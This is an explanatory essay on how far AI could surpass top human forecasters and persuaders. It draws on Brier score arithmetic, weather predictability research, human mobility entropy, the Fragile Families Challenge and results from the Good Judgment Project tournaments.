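# How far above the best humans persuasion and forecasting could go, and how to estimate the limit

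## The claim that humans are already near the limit

Forecasting world events means assigning a probability to a possible future event, such as a party winning an election or two countries going to war within a year. Persuasion means changing what another person believes or does by communicating with them. For years, researchers have measured forecasting with tournaments that score people on many questions, and persuasion with experiments that compare people who met a persuader with people who did not. The most accurate tournament forecasters are called "superforecasters", a term that comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme of the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

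AI systems now compete with people in both fields, which has revived the question of how much better than the best humans anyone or anything could be. Chess had a lot of room above the best humans, and engines now routinely beat the world champion. No person or machine can do better than chance at calling fair coin tosses. Persuasion and forecasting fall somewhere between these extremes, and informed people disagree about where.

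### The prediction and its wording

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI has very little room to surpass the best humans at persuasion and forecasting. Their wider thesis is that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They think machines far outplay humans at chess because humans are slow and chess rewards fast sequential calculation, but few real-world tasks need such speed. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast part and keep charge of the rest.

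*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that many other areas have a high "irreducible error", the error that even the best possible forecaster would make because nothing knowable at the time determines the outcome. It claims that human performance there is already "essentially near that limit". In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan sorts what limits human ability into limits of computation (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and limits of knowledge (medical research), and sums up the thesis as "most tasks aren't like chess".

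In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name forecasting and persuasion as two areas of high irreducible error. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The prediction is about trained humans, "particularly" teams and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". An AI that beats one superforecaster working alone has therefore not yet beaten the opponent that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. They don't put a number on "meaningfully", and they concede that it is unclear how much allowance to make for familiar minor failings, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.) Readers could therefore disagree about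 whether an AI that won only because it never got tired had proved the prediction false.

The self-interest condition excludes the most evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate it with *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. In some of its tests, people only reported whether they believed a claim after talking with an AI, which required no sacrifice. Others involved a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, but people also give to charity without being persuaded. Such tests are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

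The same objection applies to newer work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured agreement with policy positions and donations out of a £1 bonus, so even a large AI advantage on these measures does not refute the narrow prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest. Such an advantage does count against the broader premise from which Narayanan and Kapoor derive that prediction, which is that humans are near the limit in persuasion generally.

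They put no probability on any of this, and describe the essay's picture of the future as their median outcome. Scott Alexander, who takes the other side, does give a probability in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He considers two possibilities. Either humans are already close to a fundamental limit on how predictable world events are, and AI systems will level off at or slightly above the human level, or the systems will keep improving until they are far better than the top humans. He is "about 70-30" in favour of the second, though he expects no miracles.

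A month earlier, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had called the prediction a "great test case". He generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he had thought about this prediction longer than about any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He reasons that if AI forecasting levels off at the level of the top humans, there may be something special about that level, and the same could hold for persuasion and research. If AI forecasting keeps improving beyond that level, other AI skills may do so too.

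Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote an early study of how much prediction markets add to simple statistics, rejects that inference in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next few years, because most of what people want to predict is about as chaotic as next month's weather. He expects it to become wildly superhuman at most other things.

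The dispute is over how far the limit lies above the best humans. Everyone in it agrees that the limit is somewhere between present human performance and perfect foresight. As Alexander observes, there must be some room for improvement, if only because the best forecaster sometimes has a bad day, but perfection is impossible because one can always ask about quantum events that are unpredictable even in principle.

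### Ceiling, headroom and peak human performance

The ceiling is the best possible performance at a task, given stated information, time and means of acting. Peak human performance is what the best humans achieve at that task, and headroom is the difference between the two. All three change with the conditions, so "humans are near the ceiling" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans, what they know and how long they have to work.

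Whether a system outperforms humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Alexander sketches a forecasting scale on which the average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. He places the aggregated crowd at about 25, professional superforecasters at 35, and the best team in the world, under optimal conditions, at 40 to 50. Some of these scores are guesses from rough arithmetic, so the exact spacing is unreliable. Still, a system that scored 38 would beat the professionals and lose to the team, so two honest people could report opposite results.

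*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that the platform's Pros, paid forecasters selected for their strong records, were well ahead of individual bots as of May 2026. In July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

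Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objected to the July comparison. Its superforecasters had supplied the human figures in July 2024, but they worked largely alone and updated little, whereas discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, reports that teams consistently outperformed individuals in the original project's randomised trials. The company has an obvious interest here because it sells superforecasters' work, but the complaint is apt because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction specifically mentions teams. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch, also writing for Good Judgment, adds that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment Superforecasters either, and asks for a match with the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules.

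The human with tools is harder to define. If the tools can include a frontier AI model, every improvement in AI also improves the human it is compared with. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes this point against Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. If human intelligence is defined to include that help, the statement is true by definition.

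The objection is fair against the general statement but weaker against the forecasting prediction, which refers to "simple automated tools". That phrase plausibly covers a spreadsheet or a program that averages a team's forecasts, but not a language model that does the research. Chess suggests watching for the point at which the human stops contributing. Garry Kasparov long maintained that a human and a computer together beat the strongest computer alone, but by the critic's account the human partner stopped being of any use around 2013.

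The answer also depends on how much time the humans get. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. He estimates that a team of human superforecasters would need weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. In five minutes, a person could read only a handful of those sources. In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the AI was held to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI had its advantage when it could write faster than any person, so how to interpret that advantage depends on whether typing speed counts as a "minor" human limitation.

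Scores also depend on the information set, meaning everything a forecaster can know when making the forecast. A forecaster who can see a prediction market's price can copy it, and the score then mostly reflects the market's skill. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. The type of question also matters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander judges that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but leaves open how it does on conditional, causal and long-term ones.

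### How to score a forecast and a persuader

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up a dispute over how to grade weather forecasts that had already lasted more than half a century. For yes-or-no events, the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the score that bears his name as

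Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

where N is the number of events, fₜ is the probability forecast for event t, and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Saying 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a natural mark for knowing nothing.

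The score can also measure the slack that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. Suppose each of a large group of events has a true chance of 80%. A forecaster who says 80% every time will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while an overconfident forecaster who says 90% will average 0.17. That overconfidence worsens the score by 0.01, so an AI that led a human team by 0.01 might owe its whole lead to avoiding overconfidence.

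A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were, since anyone can score close to 0 on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Alexander therefore says that one can only compare forecasters with each other, and that any sense of absolute scale comes from including groups whose ability people already have a feel for, such as the general public or CIA analysts.

The standard measure of persuasion is the persuasive effect, the average difference in attitude or behaviour between people randomly assigned to meet the persuader and a control group who do not. If agreement with a policy averages 60 on a 100-point scale after a persuasive talk and 52 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 8 points. Comparing with a control group is better than comparing the same people before and after the talk, because people's answers can drift when they are asked the same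 question twice. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so that any effect of merely chatting with a machine cancels out.

An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone shifted by 8 points, or that one person in ten shifted by 80 and the rest didn't move. The second case would matter far more to anyone worried about people taking drastic action.

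### What evidence can say about a ceiling

The limit on performance is at least as high as the best anyone has achieved. If part of the outcome is provably unpredictable, the limit is also no higher than the remaining part allows. The headroom above the best humans can't exceed the gap between these two bounds.

Suppose half the questions in a set concern fair coin tosses and half have answers that a sufficiently well-informed forecaster could know for certain. No one can sustain an average Brier score below 0.25 on the tosses, so the best sustainable average for the whole set is 0.125. If the best human team averages 0.17 over many such sets and an AI averages 0.15, there is room to beat the team by at least 0.02, because the AI already does, and by at most 0.045, the difference between 0.17 and 0.125.

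With real forecasting questions, nobody can tell us which ones are as unpredictable as coin tosses. Whenever a person or system does better than any before, that result gives a new lower bound on the limit, but upper bounds are much harder to establish. In persuasion, the measurement scale provides an upper bound. If the control group averages 52 on a scale that ends at 100, no persuader can produce an effect above 48 points, but this bound is too loose to show whether humans are already near the limit.

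A forecaster can beat the ceiling by luck, so a single good score is not a reliable lower bound on it. About one in a thousand people who guess ten coin tosses with full confidence will get them all right and have a Brier score of 0, which is better than the ceiling for coin tosses. The Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander notes that luck plays a large part in every such contest. Only an average over many questions, or repeated wins, can show that the ceiling is at least as high as the score.

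A long plateau in human performance doesn't show that nobody could do better, either. The LessWrong critic gives protein structure prediction as a counterexample. According to *AI is not normal technology*, humans had stalled at around 40% accuracy before AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, reached around 90%. But a protein already has a structure to discover, while the result of next year's election may not be settled yet, so the example leaves open whether election forecasts can improve.

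This makes the prediction easier to refute than to confirm. If an AI beat a well-run human team using simple tools, by a clear margin and over enough questions, that would refute the forecasting half without any theory of randomness. If AI levelled off at the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted correctly, but perhaps for the wrong reason, since training methods could also cause AI to stall. Confirming their reason would require a direct measurement of the irreducible error, which the essay doesn't include.

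## Why some events cannot be predicted better, and how that limit is measured

### The floor under a forecasting score

The irreducible error in a forecast follows from the arithmetic of the Brier score. Suppose an event has a true chance q, given everything the forecaster can know, and she forecasts p. With chance q the event happens and she scores (1 − p)². Otherwise she scores p². Her expected score is

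q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) doesn't contain p, so her forecast can't change it. The term (p − q)² is her penalty for missing the true chance, and she could avoid it by forecasting q. If q is 0.9 and she says 0.8, her expected score is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The lowest possible expected score is 0.09, so she could improve by only 0.01.

Because the formula squares the miss, forecasters who are already close to the true chance have little left to gain. A miss of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the expected score, a miss of 10 adds 0.01, and a miss of 5 adds 0.0025. The floor is highest, at 0.25, for an event with an even chance, and falls to 0 as the outcome becomes certain.

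Nobody can observe q, the chance that a single event happens. A government falls or survives the year, and either result is compatible with a forecast of 90%. Measuring q directly would require running the same year a thousand times and counting how often the government fell.

The true chance also depends on what the forecaster knows. A coin toss has an even chance of landing heads for someone watching from across the room, but not for someone who has measured the coin's speed and spin as it leaves the hand. So new information can lower the floor. Suppose a question stands at 50%, with a floor of 0.25, and a reliable report will move the chance to either 90% or 10%. Either result lowers the floor to 0.09. On average, the floor falls by the variance of the updated chance, which here is 0.4² = 0.16. A report that would leave the chance at 50% whatever it said wouldn't lower the floor.

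With many forecasts, part of this becomes measurable. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²
- uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Here the forecaster gave the probability pₖ to nₖ of the N events, oₖ is the share of those nₖ events that happened, and o is the share of all N events that happened. The calibration term is an error, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, so larger is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

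Suppose a forecaster estimates the chances of 100 events. She gives fifty of them an 80% chance, and 45 happen. She gives the other fifty a 20% chance, and 5 happen. Half of the events happened, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.4, so resolution is 0.4² = 0.16. Each forecast differs from its group's rate by 0.1, so the calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01. Her score is 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.10.

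Her record shows that she could have scored 0.09 by saying 90% and 10% instead, but not whether 0.09 was the best achievable score. Perhaps each of the first fifty events really had a 90% chance. Or perhaps 45 were bound to happen and 5 were bound not to, and a better-informed forecaster could have told which was which. In that case the best achievable score was 0. Because a track record reveals poor calibration but not missing resolution, researchers have to estimate the limit in some other way.

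### Weather and the two-week limit

Meteorologists can rerun a computer model from almost the same starting state and see how far the runs drift apart, which nobody can do with the real world. In the 1960s Edward Lorenz used simple models to show that tiny errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no better than using the weather from a random day in the same season.

If forecast errors doubled every two days, each halving of the starting error would add two days of useful forecast, with no fixed limit. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may have such a limit, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms and then spread to them. Each refinement of the measurements would then add less time than the one before. If the first added five days, the next two and a half, and so on by halves, the total would never exceed ten days, however good the instruments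 became. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere and extrapolated from that rate.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit for weather in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They ran the daily forecasting model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for 20 days from six starting dates, ten times from each. In one set of runs, the starting states differed by as much as real observations leave uncertain. In the other, they differed by a tenth of that. They concluded that useful forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes reached about 10 days,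 up from 7 days thirty years earlier, and that starting data ten times better would extend that by as much as 5 days. One run from a near-perfect start on 24 December 2015 predicted slightly warm weather over northern Europe 15 days later, but a cold spell arrived.

This design compares a model with itself, so it gives the atmosphere's limit only if errors grow in the model as they do in reality. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of such estimates depends on the model. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned both the method and the experiments, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) summarises the exchange.

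AI weather models have brought forecasts somewhat closer to the limit. ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own AI model in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, that model's errors out to 15 days are 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables, and it gives up to a day of extra notice for rain and snow. If the two-week estimate is right, forecasts of large-scale weather may therefore be able to gain only a few more days.

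Vonich and Hakim doubt that this limit is right. They worked backwards from the known weather of 2020 using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 starting times, they adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to what actually followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days.

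Those adjustments required knowing the later weather, so no forecaster could have made them at the time. They may have corrected GraphCast's own faults as well as errors in the observations. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The experiment is evidence that better starting data could extend forecasts further ahead than the theory allows, but it doesn't show how much further.

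AI weather models may also not be reliable tools for measuring the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that these models lack the butterfly effect, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast movements of the air. The models learn the average influence of those movements without following them individually, which improves large-scale forecasts. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed much more butterfly-like error growth and stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

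Two runs of such a model can therefore stay close together for longer than two real atmospheres would. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the AI models aren't missing much. The evidence doesn't yet settle which view is right.

A calculated limit can also be badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's AI models learn from about 40 years. The estimate was based on a method that searches the records for a day resembling today and copies what came next, whereas neural networks learn a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere turns into another.

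### Entropy and the movements of phone users

Researchers have no known equations for human behaviour that they could run twice and compare, so some measure how repetitive the behaviour is instead. Entropy, measured in bits, is the uncertainty about the next item in a sequence, given the items before it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a sequence that never varies has an entropy of 0.

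A result from information theory, Fano's inequality, turns entropy into a limit on prediction. If a person moves among S places and her sequence of places has entropy H, then no method can name her next place more often than a share Π of the time, where Π solves

H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(S − 1)

For someone with 75 places and an entropy of 0.8 bits, Π comes out at 93%.

The best-known use of this method is a 2010 paper in Science by Chaoming Song and colleagues. They estimated roughly where each of 50,000 mobile phone users was from hour to hour, using three months of records of which masts handled their calls. The limit averaged 93%. The figure is high partly because most people spend every night in one place, which makes many of the hourly locations easy to predict.

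Researchers have to estimate the entropy, usually by compressing the record, since a repetitive sequence compresses well. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that these estimates approach the true value very slowly. With short records or many places, they are usually too high, so the calculated limit on prediction is too low. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the standard calculation also leaves out long-range patterns in people's movements. If both criticisms are correct, a good enough method could beat the published limit.

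The limit also depends on the data. In *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021), the same approach gave limits that clustered around 40% for users of Gowalla, an app on which people announced the places they visited. Some of those users visited a great many places, and 23 never went to the same place twice. These limits are about half as high as the one from the earlier dataset because they apply to a different prediction, which place a person will announce next rather than where she is each hour.

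Even a perfect entropy estimate would give the accuracy limit only for forecasts based on the person's own past movements. The limit would be higher for a forecaster who could also read her calendar.

### Simulated worlds and the spread of posts

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) studied whether people fail to predict hits because their models are poor or because success is partly luck. They tried to predict how many times Twitter users would retweet a post, using only information available before it was posted.

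They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. For yes-or-no events, R² is a rescaled Brier score, and the forecaster in the 100-question example above would have an R² of 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.6.

The data covered 852 million posts containing links, made by 51 million users in February 2015. Martin and colleagues trained models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Their best R² was 0.42, or 0.48 on the posts for which they had complete information. How often people had passed on the same author's earlier posts predicted almost as well as everything else combined. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation was random.

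To test the idea, they built a simulated Twitter with 7 million users, in which each post spread like an infection. They started 1,000 separate cascades from each combination of author and infectiousness, 8 billion in all, and measured how much the results varied when everything knowable was the same. A forecaster with perfect knowledge would reach an R² of 0.93 if all posts were equally infectious, but only 0.60 if infectiousness varied by just 15% between posts, because the more infectious posts have larger and far more variable cascades.

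Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are probably close to what their models achieved. But they built luck into their simulated Twitter, where chance decides whether each follower passes a post on. A real follower passes it on because she happens to be online, or because she hasn't yet seen the story elsewhere, and a forecaster who knew such things could predict some of those decisions. The 0.60 limit applies to someone who knows the author and the quality of the post but not what the followers are doing or have already seen. Martin and colleagues call their simulation a dramatic simplification and expect more realistic ones to give somewhat different numbers.

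They also exclude data on how a post does in its first hours, since that wouldn't help anyone design a successful post. Predictions that use early results are much more accurate, as with films after the opening weekend. Forecasters of world events are usually allowed to update as news comes in, so their limit is higher than the limit for predictions made at the moment of posting.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

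Another way to look for the limit is to have many teams predict the same outcomes. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, and they published the results in 2020. The challenge used a survey that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams received data from birth to age 9 and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade average, perseverance, household hardship, eviction, a caregiver's job loss, and a caregiver's participation in job training.

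No team did well. The best R² for grades was 0.19, and the winning entries were only modestly better than a simple formula with four expert-chosen variables. R² matters here because raw Brier scores would have looked excellent. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. Predicting a 6% chance of eviction for every family gives a Brier score of about 0.056 without identifying which families are at risk.

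In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) investigated why the predictions had failed. Interviews with families in the survey led them to split the error much as the formula at the start of this section does. Irreducible error is the variation among children who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average for such children.

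The researchers held 114 interviews in 40 families, and deliberately included many children whose grades had been far above or below the best prediction. The person leading each interview didn't know how the child's grades compared with the prediction. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a settled childhood until her father died, after the period covered by the prediction data. Her mother became depressed, and Bella later dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and played video games. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, which the survey hadn't recorded. A third girl had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, but the relationship was much worse than that.

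These stories show how the survey could miss something important, but not how much of the error each kind of gap explains. Almost any family can offer a reason for bad grades afterwards, so we would need to compare these families with others that had similar troubles but whose children did fine. Lundberg and colleagues didn't find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions, which is more telling than the stories.

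Learning error was probably large too. The teams had 12,942 survey facts about each child but only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if every fact were a yes or no, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

Scores were also low across a much larger set of outcomes than those six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen models did no better than guessing the average, and the typical gain over a formula with one variable was 0.01. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63) and the child's height (0.62). For height, a formula using only sex and height at age 9 did as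 well as the elaborate procedure.

### When every method stops at the same error

The 160 teams, and then thousands of models per outcome, all reached about the same error, but this doesn't prove that the error is the lowest possible or that life outcomes are close to random.

When methods that use the same data agree, other information could still improve the forecast. Suppose a hidden card decides whether a light comes on, and half the cards say yes. No statistician who studied only the record of past lights would beat a Brier score of 0.25, but someone who could see the card would score 0. Agreement among the statisticians would be excellent evidence that the record holds no more information, but no evidence about the card.

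All the teams in the Challenge learned from the same small set of children, with the same kinds of information about them, so they could also all have been stuck with the same learning error. Lundberg and colleagues note that data on more people would reduce learning error but not irreducible error, while more facts about each person would reduce irreducible error but could make learning harder. If adding people stops improving the score, the remaining error is probably irreducible with that information. If adding new kinds of information also stops helping, the case for a real limit becomes much stronger.

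Some evidence suggests that different information would improve predictions. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey predicted these events better than a large government register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. Newer methods, which Cantrell and colleagues didn't test, might also help.

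The Twitter research shows that an apparent limit can move. Before Martin and colleagues, another team had also found that an author's past success was by far the best predictor and that further facts added little. Their best R² was about 0.34. With more data and richer descriptions of users, Martin and colleagues reached 0.42 to 0.48. The datasets differ, so part of the gain may not be real, but it would have been premature to call 0.34 the limit.

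AI systems and human forecasters both work mostly from public information. If they reach the same score, as several systems and the median superforecaster roughly did in July 2026, this could be because the events can't be predicted any better or because both read the same news. The argument for a limit would be stronger if forecasters with secret intelligence or private company data also did no better.

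### Forecasts that change the outcome, and opponents who randomise

Some forecasts change the true chance of the event they predict, which we have so far treated as fixed. In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example, from 1948, a bank fails because depositors believe a rumour that it will.

Suppose a trusted forecaster can cause or prevent a bank run. If she publishes a 95% chance of collapse, depositors flee and the chance becomes 95%. If she publishes 5%, they stay and the chance becomes 5%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.0475. Her low error comes from her influence, so it is weak evidence of foresight. The equal scores also give her no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

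Warnings work the other way. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of coming if the defenders do nothing and a 10% chance if they mobilise, and they mobilise whenever the published forecast is 50% or higher. A forecaster who keeps her number private can forecast 90% and expect a score of 0.09. If she has to publish, any forecast she gives will be wrong, because publishing 90% makes the defenders mobilise, which lowers the chance to 10%, and publishing 10% keeps them at home, which raises it to 90%. Her best option is to publish 50% and expect a score of 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing, even though she knows exactly how everyone will react.

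Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a self-consistent election forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the published number. But such a forecast may not be useful. If the chance of attack fell steadily from 90% to 10% as the published forecast rose from 0 to 100%, the only self-consistent forecast would be 50%, and the expected score would still be 0.25.

An opponent can also deliberately raise the lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect. A commander who must send a convoy down one of two equally good roads, and knows that the enemy is trying to guess which, can choose by tossing a coin. Before the toss, nobody can expect a score below 0.25, however intelligent they are and even if they know everything the commander is thinking.

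If one road is much safer than the other, the commander has to take more risk to stay unpredictable. She will want to use the safer road more often, and if she uses it 80% of the time, the floor drops to 0.16. People are also bad at acting randomly without a coin. For example, they tend to switch too often, and a patient opponent can exploit the pattern. Secrecy differs from randomness because a leader who has secretly decided to invade has already fixed all or most of the outcome, so a photograph of troops loading ammunition can lower the floor at once.

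## What forecasting tournaments show about the best humans

Most of what researchers know about how well the best humans forecast comes from tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, ran between 2011 and 2015.

### The Good Judgment Project

In IARPA's forecasting tournament, five university-based groups recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. More than 25,000 people made well over a million forecasts (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016, *Superforecasting*). The questions resembled those intelligence agencies ask their analysts, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Topics ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice because IARPA wanted to measure general forecasting skill rather than knowledge of one region.

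The Good Judgment Project won by a wide margin every year, its leaders report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues). IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, which had 199 questions. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, and 83% were men. They could change a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed. Their score averaged the error over every day, so being right early helped. They earned $150 to $250 a year regardless of accuracy, so the best forecasters competed mostly for places on a leaderboard.

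The project added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score. We halve its scores below, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

The researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others shared news and arguments in teams of up to 25. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five teams of 12 as the first superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

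| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved the average score of people working alone by 0.015, and teamwork improved the average score of untrained people by 0.035. Superforecasters were another 0.045 ahead of the trained teams. People chose which questions to answer, which could distort these averages, but superforecasters still had a large lead when Mellers and colleagues compared people question by question.

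Random assignment makes it likely that training and teamwork caused the improvements in the other groups. The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain because they had already proved accurate, now had one another as teammates, and worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Keeping forecasts up to date matters a lot. When people in the tournament said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

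### Skill and luck

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the first superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row. If they had just been lucky, they would have fallen back to the average in their second year.

This is a little too good to come from skill alone. Anyone who finishes in the top 2% was probably also somewhat lucky, so even skilled forecasters should slip somewhat the next year. Joining an elite team probably raised their accuracy enough to make up for the lost luck, so we can't tell how much of their lead would have lasted if they had kept working as before.

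A cleaner test is to compare forecasters who stayed in the same conditions. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.38 between ordinary forecasters' rankings in consecutive years. With that correlation, someone who beat 80% of her group one year would, on average, beat about 61% the next. The figure leaves out everyone who moved up to the elite teams, so it probably understates how stable skill is across the whole range.

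Personal traits also predicted accuracy, so the results weren't all luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that the best forecasters were better at spotting patterns, more open-minded and better informed about geopolitics, and that they treated forecasting as a skill to practise. In the third year, returning superforecasters scored about 13% better than new ones who had qualified by working alone, apparently because they had more experience or had been selected more than once.

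Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison in which teams of superforecasters were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified material. If the classified material added nothing, the best forecasts from public information might be close to the limit. But the analysts may have had better information and used it less well, in which case superforecasters with the same access would have done better still.

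### How accuracy falls with distance

Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The scores in the table show a similar gap over shorter periods. Superforecasters scored 0.125 in the first week of a question, about the same as untrained individuals in the last week. Better forecasters could therefore predict early much of what ordinary forecasters learned late.

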